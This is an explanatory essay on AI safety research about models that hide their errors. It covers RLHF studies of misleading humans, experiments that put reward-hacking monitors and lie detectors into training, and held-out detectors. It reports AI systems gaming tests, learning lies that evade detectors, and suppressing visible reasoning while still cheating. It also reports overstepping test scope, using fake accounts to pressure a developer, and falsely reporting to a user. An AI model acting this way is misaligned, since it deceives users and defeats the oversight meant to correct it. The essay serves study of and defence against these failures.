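Wen and colleagues then tried to find the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger, and the probe separated good programs from bad almost perfectly. The probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model, possibly because the deliberately trained model represented its code as flawed and theirs did not.

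### A bug in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they reran this study's code, planning to build on it, and found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time in the reading task.

The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training program cut each one off after 482. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it classified nearly nine in ten as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

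The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. Under the growth formula, honest attempts therefore had almost no room to improve. But the reward model could still score persuasive arguments above clumsy ones, so training selected for persuasiveness.

If the cut was unintended, it was an ordinary bug that caused a silent failure. The model produced the persuasive arguments, but the bug left it with little else to learn. What looked like a general tendency of training to conceal errors may therefore have been the result of a simple mistake.

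Wen and colleagues reject this description. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. They also never explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper mentions neither choice, although it describes the training as standard.

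Chandna and colleagues ran a corrected version of one of the two reading set-ups, the one based on general preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, while in the original it had stayed at around 50. They found no support for the claim that training teaches the model to mislead.

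Chandna and colleagues then cut the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the result did not meet their definition of reward hacking. The missing text was therefore not enough to produce the original pattern. The older model or the way it was prompted must have contributed, but they did not have the computing budget to find out which.

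Their corrected experiment didn't include human raters, so it didn't test Wen and colleagues' main measure, which is how often people accept a wrong answer. A model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing, and measuring accuracy alone wouldn't reveal this. The experiment shows that training with adequate information mostly taught the model to answer correctly, but not whether people would have caught the 28 percent of answers that were still wrong.

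Chandna and colleagues say it is clearly true that optimising for human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they question whether this study shows how strong the effect is in standard training, where paid raters supply the feedback. The raters did make mistakes, though on the reading task these can't be separated from the effect of the missing text.

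The programming result has held up better, although the training program had faults. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each answer to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code, making the programs harder to read for reasons unrelated to raters. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, though they did not rerun the experiment.

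To test the cause, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with a perfect check, as they report in an appendix to the original study. For programming, this meant that a program had to pass every test to earn the reward. Raters judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose far less than under the weaker reward. If both training runs had the same length limits, those limits can't explain the difference. Experiments that put a detector into the reward similarly vary the check. For programming, at least, the errors seem to have become more convincing because the weaker reward went to programs that passed two easy tests, though the evidence comes from one small model and ten student raters.

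## What happens to an error detector once it is used in training

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a well-behaved AI model, but nine out of ten produce a bad one. The developer also has a detector for one kind of misbehaviour, which passes 90 percent of good models and fails 90 percent of bad ones. Alignment researchers have argued over this thought experiment because the developer can use the detector in two ways, with very different results.

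One way to use the detector is to save it until training has finished, throw away any model that fails, and start again with another idea. Out of 1,000 models trained like this, 100 would be good, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 bad ones, 90 would also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore good, compared with one in ten of all the models trained. However, only 18 percent pass, so the developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

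This calculation still holds when the developer discards models that fail, because it already counts the bad models that pass, and the detector's result on one model doesn't affect how the developer trains the next. The 3/n rule no longer applies, however, because discarding failures is also a search for something that passes.

The other way is to take away reward during training whenever the model fails the detector. Suppose the detector is so easy to satisfy that a small change would let any failing bad model pass while still being bad. Training may then make that change. If it does so each time, all 1,000 models would pass, but still only 100 would be good.

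The 50 percent follows from the stated numbers, but the 10 percent is a judgement about what training does. Training changes a failing model in many small steps, and the example doesn't specify whether those steps lead to a good model or a bad one that passes. Suppose training turns a share c of the 810 bad models that would have failed into good ones, and the rest into bad ones that pass. This gives 100 + 810c good models. If c is zero, the result is the pessimistic 10 percent. If c is above about 49 percent, the penalty produces a higher share of good models than the filter, and it needs one model where the filter needs five or six.

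### Replies to the thought experiment

How much the filter helps depends on how common good models are and how much more likely they are to pass than bad ones. If one model in a hundred is good, and good models are twice as likely to pass, using the detector only after training raises the chance of a good model from 1 percent to about 2 percent. The earlier example's author accepts this. The example was a reply to people who think that a developer who detects misbehaviour can only halt development or train against the detector, when the developer can also discard the model. Adding detectors would also help. With two independent detectors as good as the one in that example, 90 percent of the models that pass both would be good.

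One commenter doubted that the ideas on the list would fail independently. If well-behaved AI is fairly easy to make, most of the ideas will work, and if it is very hard, none will. Discarding failures and trying again helps only if the difficulty is somewhere in between.

The longest reply rests on Bayes' rule, which applies to both uses of the detector:

```
odds of good after passing = odds of good before × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)
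```

In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and filtering multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, which gives even odds. Using the detector as a training penalty can change both the starting odds and the multiplier. If training makes every model pass, the multiplier falls to 1, and the penalty does better than filtering only if it has raised the starting odds above even. The reply argues that this can happen, especially early in training, when a detector may steer a model that can't yet satisfy it by other means.

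The same reply disputes that a detector that is easy to pass must lead to disguised errors. If a failing model scores ten units higher on the rest of the reward, a one-unit penalty will change little. It adds that companies may not be able to afford to discard many models when a single training run is very expensive.

The value of c depends on the model, the detector and the training method, so it can't be worked out by arithmetic alone. Researchers have therefore begun to measure what happens when they include detectors in the reward.

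### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda ran some of the most careful tests so far in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, published in November 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three tasks whose rewards have a known loophole:

- In programming puzzles, the model can replace the function that runs the tests.
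- In medical questions, the model earns full reward for agreeing with a physician's answer, but half for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests.
- In short biographies, the reward counts detail double, so the model can gain by inventing facts.

The instructions didn't invite cheating, but the model learned to cheat on all three tasks. Wong and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with the training examples in a different order each time. Without a detector, all ten runs on the programming puzzles ended in cheating, which means that either cheating answers outnumbered correct ones or correct answers had almost disappeared.

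They then added two learned detectors, one a probe of the model's internal activity and the other a much larger language model acting as a judge. Before training, the probe classified 76 percent of a set of test answers correctly and the judge 86 percent. The penalty for a flagged answer equalled the reward for a correct one. Most runs still ended in cheating. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more puzzles than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than models trained on puzzles without the loophole.

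For comparison, the researchers made artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that 90, 70 or 50 percent were correct. The 70 percent detector was less accurate than either learned detector, but it prevented cheating and preserved the model's ability to solve puzzles at least as well as they did.

As in the earlier experiments with faulty checks, the effect of training depends on whether the detector's errors are random. If a detector misses 30 percent of cheating answers at random, every style of cheating is equally likely to be caught, so training can't make cheating harder to detect.

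Suppose a system's cheating answers come in two styles, and a detector always catches the style that makes up 70 percent of them but never catches the other. The detector catches 70 percent of the cheating at first. Training against it then favours the style it misses, until it catches almost none of the cheating.

Detectors with similar accuracy before training can produce different results once they are used in training. When Wong and colleagues compared several judges, GLM 5.1 and the judge from the main experiment were 85 and 86 percent accurate beforehand. After training, models penalised by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of the test puzzles, compared with 12.7 percent for the other judge. More capable judges generally held up better, although the researchers say they would need to test more of them to be sure.

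### How much cheating can earn

A detector with random errors can still be too weak. On the programming puzzles, an answer earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, and a flagged answer lost 3. Cheating answers always passed. Around the time that cheating usually took off, about 35 percent of honest attempts solved the puzzle. With a detector that is right 90 percent of the time, the average rewards are:

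```
cheating:        3.5 − 0.9 × 3            = 0.8
honest attempt:  0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25
```

Honest attempts earn more, even though the detector wrongly penalises one in ten of them. At 70 percent accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so cheating earns more. This suggests that the 70 percent detector did well in the comparison partly because the learned detectors did so badly.

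If a is the detector's accuracy and s is the share of honest attempts that succeed, honesty earns more reward when a is greater than 1 − s/2. The model started with a 20 percent success rate on the standard puzzles, so the detector has to be right more than 90 percent of the time. On the easiest set, the model started at 49 percent, so about 76 percent accuracy is enough.

Wong and colleagues tested easier puzzles. Even without a detector, only 60 percent of runs on the easiest set ended in cheating, compared with 100 percent on the standard set. Cheating also rose sharply about 70 steps later on average. Doubling training from 400 steps to 800 made almost no difference, so the easier puzzles did more than delay cheating. The formula can't explain this result, since cheating always earns more reward when nothing penalises it. A likelier reason is that training reinforces a cheating answer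 less when many of the answers around it also earn full reward, because the cheating answer stands out less.

Small or infrequent penalties left cheating in place. Larger penalties suppressed it more often, but they also made the detector a bigger part of the reward, and models adapted more to the detector. In the harshest setting, 40 percent of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

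In one test, the researchers used the true labels as a perfect detector and discarded every cheating answer from training without penalising it. Four out of ten runs still learned to cheat. The labels counted an answer as cheating only if the trick worked and the solution was wrong, so failed tricks and tricks with a correct solution stayed in the training data.

In the other two tasks, the researchers combined easier examples with better or more sensitive detectors. With an improved judge, the share of medical answers that accepted a wrong diagnosis fell by 23 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, and the share of biographies padded with invented facts fell by 86 points. An improved probe worked about as well on the medical questions but cut the share of padded biographies by only 9 points. No method removed cheating completely without some loss of performance.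 All these results come from one small model and from loopholes the researchers already knew about, which makes a detector easier to build.

### What a near-zero reading means

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives developers something like the log in the installation example, and a way to penalise a model for planning to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave an early demonstration of the risk in 2025. They trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning and penalised signs that it intended to cheat. The reasoning stopped triggering the penalty, but the model went on cheating. A developer who looked only at the detector's readings would have concluded that the penalty was working. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) take the lesson to be that a penalty can suppress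 visible evidence faster than it suppresses the behaviour itself.

To examine such readings, Zhou and Tao trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on short programming tasks. One visible test for each task determined the reward, and the researchers kept other tests out of training. When the model cheated, it usually wrote code that returned the answer the visible test expected.

The researchers used three detectors. One was a probe, and the other two estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because cheating answers in this task tended to be fixed from the start. Of these two, one checked at a single point and the other at five. All three detectors passed a trial beforehand, rating a cheating answer as more suspicious than an honest one 73 to 78 percent of the time. The researchers then ran training three times with each detector.

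| Detector in the reward | Reading at the end | Cheating answers in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Early answer, five points | Median of 0 in every run | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early answer, one point | Median of 0 in every run | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| Probe | Near 0 in every run | 95%, 97%, 96% |

The median detector reading was zero both in a run with 9 percent cheating and in one with 94 percent. The average reading was no more reliable. With the one-point detector, it was lower in the run with 93 percent cheating than in either of the other two. Only the tests kept out of training showed which runs had more cheating.

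Zhou and Tao say that their penalty made a zero reading easy to reach, so the zeros are not surprising in themselves. Three runs for each detector are enough to show that both outcomes occur, but not how often. Training stopped after 120 steps, so the runs with little cheating might have changed with more training.

The probe, by contrast, failed silently because of an ordinary bug. Its reading was near zero from the first recorded step, before training could have taught the model anything about it. In the trial, the researchers had applied the probe at the end of the finished code, but the training program applied it after a further question and answer, where it gave almost the same reading for everything. Anyone who saw only the final reading could have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped cheating or had learned to get past the probe.

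A detector can also get worse during training when there are no errors for it to find. In one run by Wong and colleagues, the model never cheated, but a very sensitive probe flagged about 60 percent of its answers at the start and almost none by the end. The probe was raising fewer false alarms, but it had also become worse at recognising real cheating. When the researchers tested it on a set of known cheating answers, it caught 48 percent of them, down from 89 percent before training. If the model had started to cheat later, the probe would probably have missed much of it.

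### When training against a lie detector produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, identified conditions under which penalising what a detector finds makes a model more honest rather than leading it to disguise its errors.

Researchers built a collection of about 65,000 conversations in which someone asks an assistant about facts the assistant has been given. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything has gone wrong with an app that recently recommended unsuitable material to children. Each conversation has a truthful reply and a reply that contradicts the facts. The researchers trained a lie detector on 5 percent of the conversations and used it to label the rest. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 point, and a detected lie −1. These scores imitate raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something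 warns them, so a model that lies without being detected still gets the highest score.

If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie earns an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. This exceeds the reward for telling the truth only when t is below one third, so a detector that caught half of all lies should have been enough to make honesty earn more than lying.

When a model was trained with GRPO against a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, it lied in 8 percent of its replies. With a detector that caught 57 percent, it lied in 93 percent. The switch from mostly lying to mostly honest replies came at a detection rate of roughly 70 to 75 percent, more than twice the rate that would be needed if the detector missed lies at random. Its misses had a pattern, and the model learned in training to tell the kinds of lies it missed.

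The training method and the penalty for moving away from the original model also made a large difference. Unlike GRPO, DPO learns from a fixed collection of paired replies, so training never scores the model's own new replies. With DPO, models lied in fewer than 25 percent of replies at realistic detection rates. The penalty kept models closer to the original, which was already fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a weak penalty led to about 90 percent undetected lies, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The size of the penalty mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90 percent of lies.

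Many lies from the models that had learned to lie during training scored just low enough to pass the detector, but still clearly higher than truthful replies. A stricter threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have flagged more truthful replies.

Cundy and Gleave warn that larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected, although detectors also tend to improve with model size. Developers who train reasoning models now often use a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, so one of the conditions for honesty, a strong penalty, may be hard to meet. The experiment also used a formula to simulate the raters.

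Jiang, Li and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *HACKTRACE* (October 2026). They trained a detector on about 133,000 labelled attempts at programming problems, counting an attempt as cheating whether or not the trick worked. This avoids the narrow definition that undermined the perfect detector. Their detector reads the internal activity that the model already produces as it writes. Given a cheating and an honest answer to the same problem, its main versions rated the cheating one as more suspicious 98 to 99 percent of the time.

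Without a penalty, cheating accounted for 82 to 91 percent of the answers that passed the visible tests. With a strong penalty based on the detector, it accounted for 1 to 5 percent. Honest answers that passed rose from 5–8 percent of all attempts to 27–32 percent, so the model did not simply stop producing passing answers. A model almost twice the size gave similar results.

The size of the penalty was critical here too. A passing answer earned 1 point. With a penalty of half a point, a detected cheat still earned more than an honest attempt that failed, which got nothing, and 81 percent of passing answers were cheats. With a penalty of 1 point, the two earned about the same, and 30 percent of passing answers were still cheats. Jiang and colleagues got their best results with penalties of 2 and 10 points. Wong and colleagues mostly used a penalty that made a detected cheat and an honest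 failure earn the same, which may be one reason their learned detectors did so poorly.

The detectors also differed in what they were trained on. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on the same kinds of task and cheating that it would later have to catch. The standard probe in Wong and colleagues' programming experiment was trained on unrelated examples of deception. Wong and colleagues also built a probe from answers produced in three of their runs where the model had cheated. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model didn't cheat in any of them. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, but the model adapted to it.

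A developer can't collect examples of a cheat that nobody has noticed. Jiang and colleagues obtained their examples by giving instructions that permitted shortcuts. Under neutral instructions, they found cheating in only 0.9 percent of attempts. On a different set of programming tasks, the detector version that had done best in selection rated the cheating answer higher only 63 percent of the time.

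### Keeping a detector out of training

Jiang and colleagues also used a much simpler detector, which looks only at the text of the finished files, as a penalty in training. Early on, it rated a passing cheat as more suspicious than a passing honest answer 96 percent of the time. After 240 steps, that figure was 14 percent, so it usually rated the honest answer as more suspicious. Cheating had returned to 46 percent of passing answers, and the detector gave low readings to 339 of 344 cheats. Their main detector, which was not used in this training run, still flagged 96 percent of them.

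When a detector is part of the reward, training pushes the model towards outputs in which that detector finds few errors, whether or not the model improves. Developers can therefore keep a separate, held-out detector out of training so that its verdicts don't shape the model. A low reading from the held-out detector is better evidence of improvement, because training didn't directly optimise for it.

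A detector can lose accuracy even when it is kept out of the reward. In three runs by Wong and colleagues, the judge that supplied the penalty lost 43 percent of its accuracy. Three other judges, from different companies, had played no part in training, yet they lost between 30 and 34 percent on the same answers. The judges evidently shared many weaknesses, perhaps because all were language models working from the same instructions. A held-out detector therefore has to fail on different cases from the detectors used in training, and developers can't assume that a different model will.

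How many detectors to hold out of training is disputed. An essay from June 2026 argued in detail for using more of them in training. It argued that developers already train on imperfect signals, since every rating by a person or a model judge is one. It also argued that if several strong detectors have different blind spots, misbehaviour has to get past all of them at once, so good behaviour may be the easiest thing for a model to learn. The essay accepted that such training partly favours hidden misbehaviour, and recommended keeping some detectors for evaluation.

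A second detector helps less the more its blind spots overlap with those of the first. Two detectors that each miss 30 percent of cheating answers will together miss 9 percent if their errors are independent, but 30 percent if they miss the same answers. The results from the unused judges suggest that the overlap can be large for similar detectors. Even a 9 percent gap can grow during training, although a rare kind of cheating may never appear often enough for training to reinforce it.

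Critics of the essay replied that developers must keep some detector, and anything closely resembling it, out of training. Otherwise they can't tell whether training produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour, because both pass every detector they have. One critic was more worried about developers gradually losing the ability to catch serious deception by reading a model's reasoning, since each time they train on that reasoning to fix everyday faults in a product, they make it less useful for detecting deception.

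The essay accepts that held-out detectors are valuable but questions whether they are indispensable. Parents, for instance, don't usually avoid teaching their children how to behave in certain situations just to test them there later. This comparison is not very reassuring, because children constantly meet situations their parents never prepared them for, and their parents see how they behave, so parents get held-out tests without planning them.

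The disagreement concerns both what developers should do now and what researchers should study. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, an essay from February 2026, Nanda defends research on training models with signals from their internal activity. He doesn't know whether using these signals to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. He also thinks the technique poses no immediate risk because it is too awkward to use in current large-scale training. Cundy and Gleave, who found conditions under which training on a detector works, still advise developers to keep additional detectors out of training.

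A held-out detector can also become part of training without anyone adding it to the reward. In the thought experiment, a developer who discards a failing model and starts again with an unrelated idea still has a 50 percent chance of getting a good one. If the developer instead keeps making small adjustments to the failing model and retesting it until it passes, they are training on the detector by hand, and the chance may fall back towards 10 percent. Real development lies between these two cases, because developers use the results of each attempt to decide what to try next.

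## Telling trained concealment from an ordinary bug, and repairing each

A developer who finds a hidden error usually sees only a wrong result that passed its checks. The right repair depends on how the error got there. In most cases, the developer can work this out by asking whether the error arose or spread because a check missed it, and whether anyone intended it.

| | Nobody intended it | Somebody intended it |
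|---|---|---|
| **Going unseen played no part** | The script that deletes the orders table | A known bug that a company ships without notice |
| **It exists because a check missed it** | The assistant that learned to discard error messages | Volkswagen's emissions software |

Suppose a company discovers a week before a release that its accounting program rounds some tax figures wrongly. A fix would take a month, so the company ships the program and says nothing. The programmers introduced the bug by accident, but the managers chose to leave it in. They may have done so only because of the deadline, in which case they would have shipped on time even if every customer had known about the bug. But if they shipped it only because they expected nobody to notice, they were relying on concealment, as Volkswagen did.

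Volkswagen installed software on certain diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* gives the agency's count of about 482,000 cars sold since 2008. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration, a separate group of engine settings, intended to run only during certification testing, which makes its intent clear.

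Ofria's digital organisms behaved much like Volkswagen's software, copying themselves slowly only on the test inputs, but no engineer had designed them to do so. Someone who saw only the behaviour could not have told the two cases apart, so an investigator also needs the history. That means documents and admissions for a car company, and the reward and earlier versions for a trained model.

A case can also move from one cell to another. If a developer learns that its model hides failures and keeps the same reward because customers like the results, somebody now intends the concealment to continue. If "anyone" includes the AI system itself, a model that hides its errors according to a plan also belongs in the same cell as Volkswagen.

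### Hollander's six cases

Yoav Hollander argues in the July 2026 Foretellix essay that most of the misalignment people see today is bug-like. An aligned system, in his definition, reliably does what the people it works for intend. He helped invent coverage-driven verification, which became the standard way to check chip designs. With this method, testers list the ways situations can differ, generate tests across the combinations, and record which combinations they have covered.

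His six cases concern an imagined medical AI:

1. It marks borderline symptoms as resolved because this raises its reward, and nobody has told it not to.
2. It is careful when a doctor is present and cuts corners otherwise, because in training the severe cases were also the ones with a doctor present.
3. It prescribes an overpriced treatment that the reward favours, and sincerely believes its own medical justification.
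4. It knowingly breaks its own rules because the reward is high enough, but doesn't hide this.
5. It cuts corners and hides the fact, but only where it expects someone to check.
6. It pursues an unintended goal over many tasks, recognises tests, and manages what the evaluators see.

In the doctor case, systematic testing can expose a failure that random testing would probably miss. Suppose one patient in 200 is severely ill with no doctor present. A test of 100 randomly chosen patients has a 61 percent chance of including no such case. A coverage-driven test varies severity and supervision separately and generates patients for all four combinations, so the failure appears at once. For partial hiding, Hollander recommends random probes of unusual situations that the system had no reason to prepare for.

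He says the comparison with bugs stops holding at the sixth case, because a system that adapts strategically to the tests can undermine the evidence testers rely on. Random probes also fail to expose partial hiding if the system behaves well whenever it classifies a situation as an evaluation.

Hollander organises his list roughly by what the system knows rather than by what caused the error. He treats the symptoms marked as resolved as a gap in the specification and would fix it by adding the missing requirement. But if the reward comes from the mark and nobody examines the patient, training favours the false mark because it passes the same check as a true one. Adding a rule against false marks won't change training unless something enforces it. The doctor case is the reverse. A system that behaves well only under supervision looks like a clear case of concealment, but the reward was correct,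 and training merely failed to separate two things that usually occurred together.

### Whether the remaining cases matter more

The usual objection is that the sixth case poses most of the danger, and Hollander concedes that it may. This is compatible with his claim, which is about how many failures are bug-like, not how much harm each kind does. If 95 of 100 failures are bug-like and do one unit of harm each, while the other five do 100 units each, the five account for 84 percent of the harm.

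He answers that removing ordinary failures makes the rest easier to interpret, because testers have fewer innocent explanations to consider. This is convincing as long as developers use the right method. If they train against the tests that found the failures, they may be left with failures that those tests miss, and the cleaner test record is then harder to interpret than the old one.

Hollander also tentatively compares his list with Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He found no clean example of the first two cases, perhaps because developers remove them before release. The middle cases were the most prominent. In a business simulation, for example, the model refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. Anthropic's automated monitoring found no long-term strategic deception, but such monitoring would be most likely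 to miss a system that fits the sixth case.

Another essay, *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, makes the opposite objection. It argues that many failures people put down to clumsiness, such as deleting important files or rewriting a test suite so that it passes, are really misalignment, because Claude Code is capable of avoiding them. This is plausible for the rewritten tests, since rewriting a test can earn reward directly. The argument is weaker for the deleted files, because being able to avoid a mistake doesn't tell us whether anything rewarded it. The programmer who wrote the clean-up script was also capable of typing the right name.

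Some incidents contain both kinds of error. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into real companies' computers during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin cites a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, but it later backed away from that explanation.

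Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the configuration closes that route to the internet, but a model that uses motivated reasoning to justify harmful actions will still take them wherever it has another route.

### Three readings of a falling bug count

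Testers often find fewer and fewer bugs even though they keep trying new approaches. Hollander gives three possible readings, and more than one can be true:

- Little is left, and the remaining risk is acceptable.
- The tests are stuck. They no longer reach the failures that remain, or they contain some telltale sign that the system responds to.
- The system is adapting strategically to the tests.

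Ordinary bugs can also look deliberately hidden. Once testers have removed the big ones, the rest turn up in increasingly obscure places, as Beizer's pesticide paradox predicts. Finding the last few bugs in strange places is therefore not evidence of strategic concealment.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents is an example of a stuck test that later improved. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

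The larger search makes it more likely that little is left, and finding the known incidents again was a useful test of the method. But with only four known incidents, a search that catches just 47 percent of incidents would still catch them all about one time in 20. The known incidents may also be the easiest to find, because the people who designed the search already knew what they looked like.

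### Tests that separate the readings

Suppose a developer has kept three successive versions of a model. The developer runs each version on the same 1,000 new tasks and checks the results much more thoroughly than during development. The numbers below are invented.

| | Errors the old check catches | Errors it misses, if little is left | Errors it misses, if the tests are stuck | Errors it misses, if the system is adapting |
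|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Version 2 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Version 3 | 10 | 3 | 50 | 160 |

A developer using only the old check would see the same steady improvement in all three situations. The number of errors the check misses also falls if the model is really getting better, stays level if developers have fixed only what the check could find, and rises if hidden errors are replacing visible ones.

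Hollander recommends a comparison of this kind, in which testers restore earlier versions and test them on scenarios and checks they have never seen. He reasons that strategic deception is unlikely to appear fully formed, and that a half-formed deceiver is easier to catch. If a gap between behaviour inside and outside tests appears in one version and grows in the next, testers could tell roughly when the concealment began.

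A rising count doesn't prove that the system has a strategy. Under the growth formula, a habit that merely passes the check more often than honest work produces the same rise. A new bug in the software around the model, for example, can also raise the count. The comparison requires a check that can find what the old one missed, which may be slow and expensive.

Training version 1 again with a better check, as Wen and colleagues did for programming, gives stronger evidence about the cause. If hidden errors increase just as much under the better check, the developer should look for another cause, such as the training program cutting passages short. A second training run may cost too much for the largest models, and a small model used instead may never learn the tricks that a large one does.

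Both methods can give falsely reassuring results if the model recognises the new tasks as tests and behaves better on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such recognition may be more common than the company believes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated. If the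 reason is training, the improvement should persist when the tests look more like ordinary use, whereas it should shrink if the reason is awareness.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how Anthropic's risk report deals with misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says the review's conclusions were not changed.

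That doubt limits how much a reassuring assessment should change people's beliefs. Suppose a method always reports low risk when the risk is low, but also does so nine times in ten when the risk is high. By Bayes' rule, a report of low risk then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so even a correct report adds almost nothing to what people believed beforehand.

### The Replit agent's false account

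The Replit agent that deleted a user's database in 2025 did two things that need separate diagnoses. One was the deletion, which looks like the agent deletions of 2026. The user was bound to notice it, and nothing suggests that it happened because a check would miss it. On the public evidence, it is the same kind of failure as the dropped orders table.

Afterwards the agent told the user, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible. This made the damage look worse than it was, so a reward for hiding failures is a poor explanation for the claim. Deceptive inflation requires the evaluator to overestimate the result, and a user who believes the data is gone for good will underestimate it. The agent may have guessed, as language models often do when they lack information. The user also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and false test reports. Such fabrications would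 fit trained concealment much better, because they made the work look more successful than it was.

Public information isn't enough to tell which it was. Nobody has published the reward that shaped how the model reports on its work, results from earlier versions in the same situation, or a comparison with a copy trained on a better check. Replit or the model's developer could still test whether the model was guessing by recreating the situation a few hundred times and varying whether the agent can see that a rollback is available. If it calls a rollback impossible only when it lacks that information, it was probably guessing. If it does so even when it has that information, it wasn't guessing, but the experiment still wouldn't show whether training rewarded such statements.

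### Repairing an ordinary bug

For the script that deletes the orders table, an engineer can follow a familiar routine:

1. Reproduce the failure. The engineer runs the script on a copy of the database and sees the table disappear. This requires a realistic copy, and a bug that depends on timing may not show up.
2. Fix the cause. Correcting the name takes a minute, though in a larger program a fix can introduce another bug.
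3. Add a test that fails on the old script and passes on the new one. It costs little to run before every release, but protects only against the mistakes it covers.
4. Add logging, so that the script records the name of each table before deleting it. This uses storage, and somebody has to read the log.

The routine works because the corrected script doesn't change in response to the new test or the new log. The engineer can also see the line that was wrong and explain why its replacement is right.

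### Why penalising the caught cases may fail

Suppose the developers of the installation assistant discover that it discards error messages. Reproducing the failure takes more work than reproducing an ordinary bug, because the assistant behaves a little differently each time. If it hides a failure in one run out of 200, the developers need about 600 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. They also have no faulty line to correct, because the behaviour comes from probabilities spread through the whole model.

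Penalising a known form of concealment leaves in place the conditions that produced it. If developers search the assistant's commands for `2>/dev/null` and penalise every case, that habit will probably fade. But suppose that for every 1,000 honest attempts there is also one run in which the assistant sends the error messages to a file that raters never open. With the pass rates from the first growth example, 35 percent for honest attempts and 90 percent for a disguise, this second trick becomes as common as honest attempts after about 13 rounds.

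A strong penalty can still work, as Jiang and colleagues found, and it takes little extra work once the detector exists. But developers need a held-out detector to tell whether the penalty has worked. A new test can serve as one only if they keep it out of the reward.

### Changing the task or the reward

Another repair is to reward honest work more than disguise. Training on easier problems does this by raising the share of honest attempts that succeed, and it reduced cheating in experiments by Wong and colleagues. But a model trained only on easy problems gets little practice on the hard ones its users will bring.

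Developers can instead give partial credit for a failure that the assistant reports openly. Let a success earn 1, an openly reported failure earn k, and a disguised failure earn 1 whenever it passes. With s and q as before, honest attempts earn more on average when

```
s + (1 − s) × k > q,   which means   k > (q − s)/(1 − s)
```

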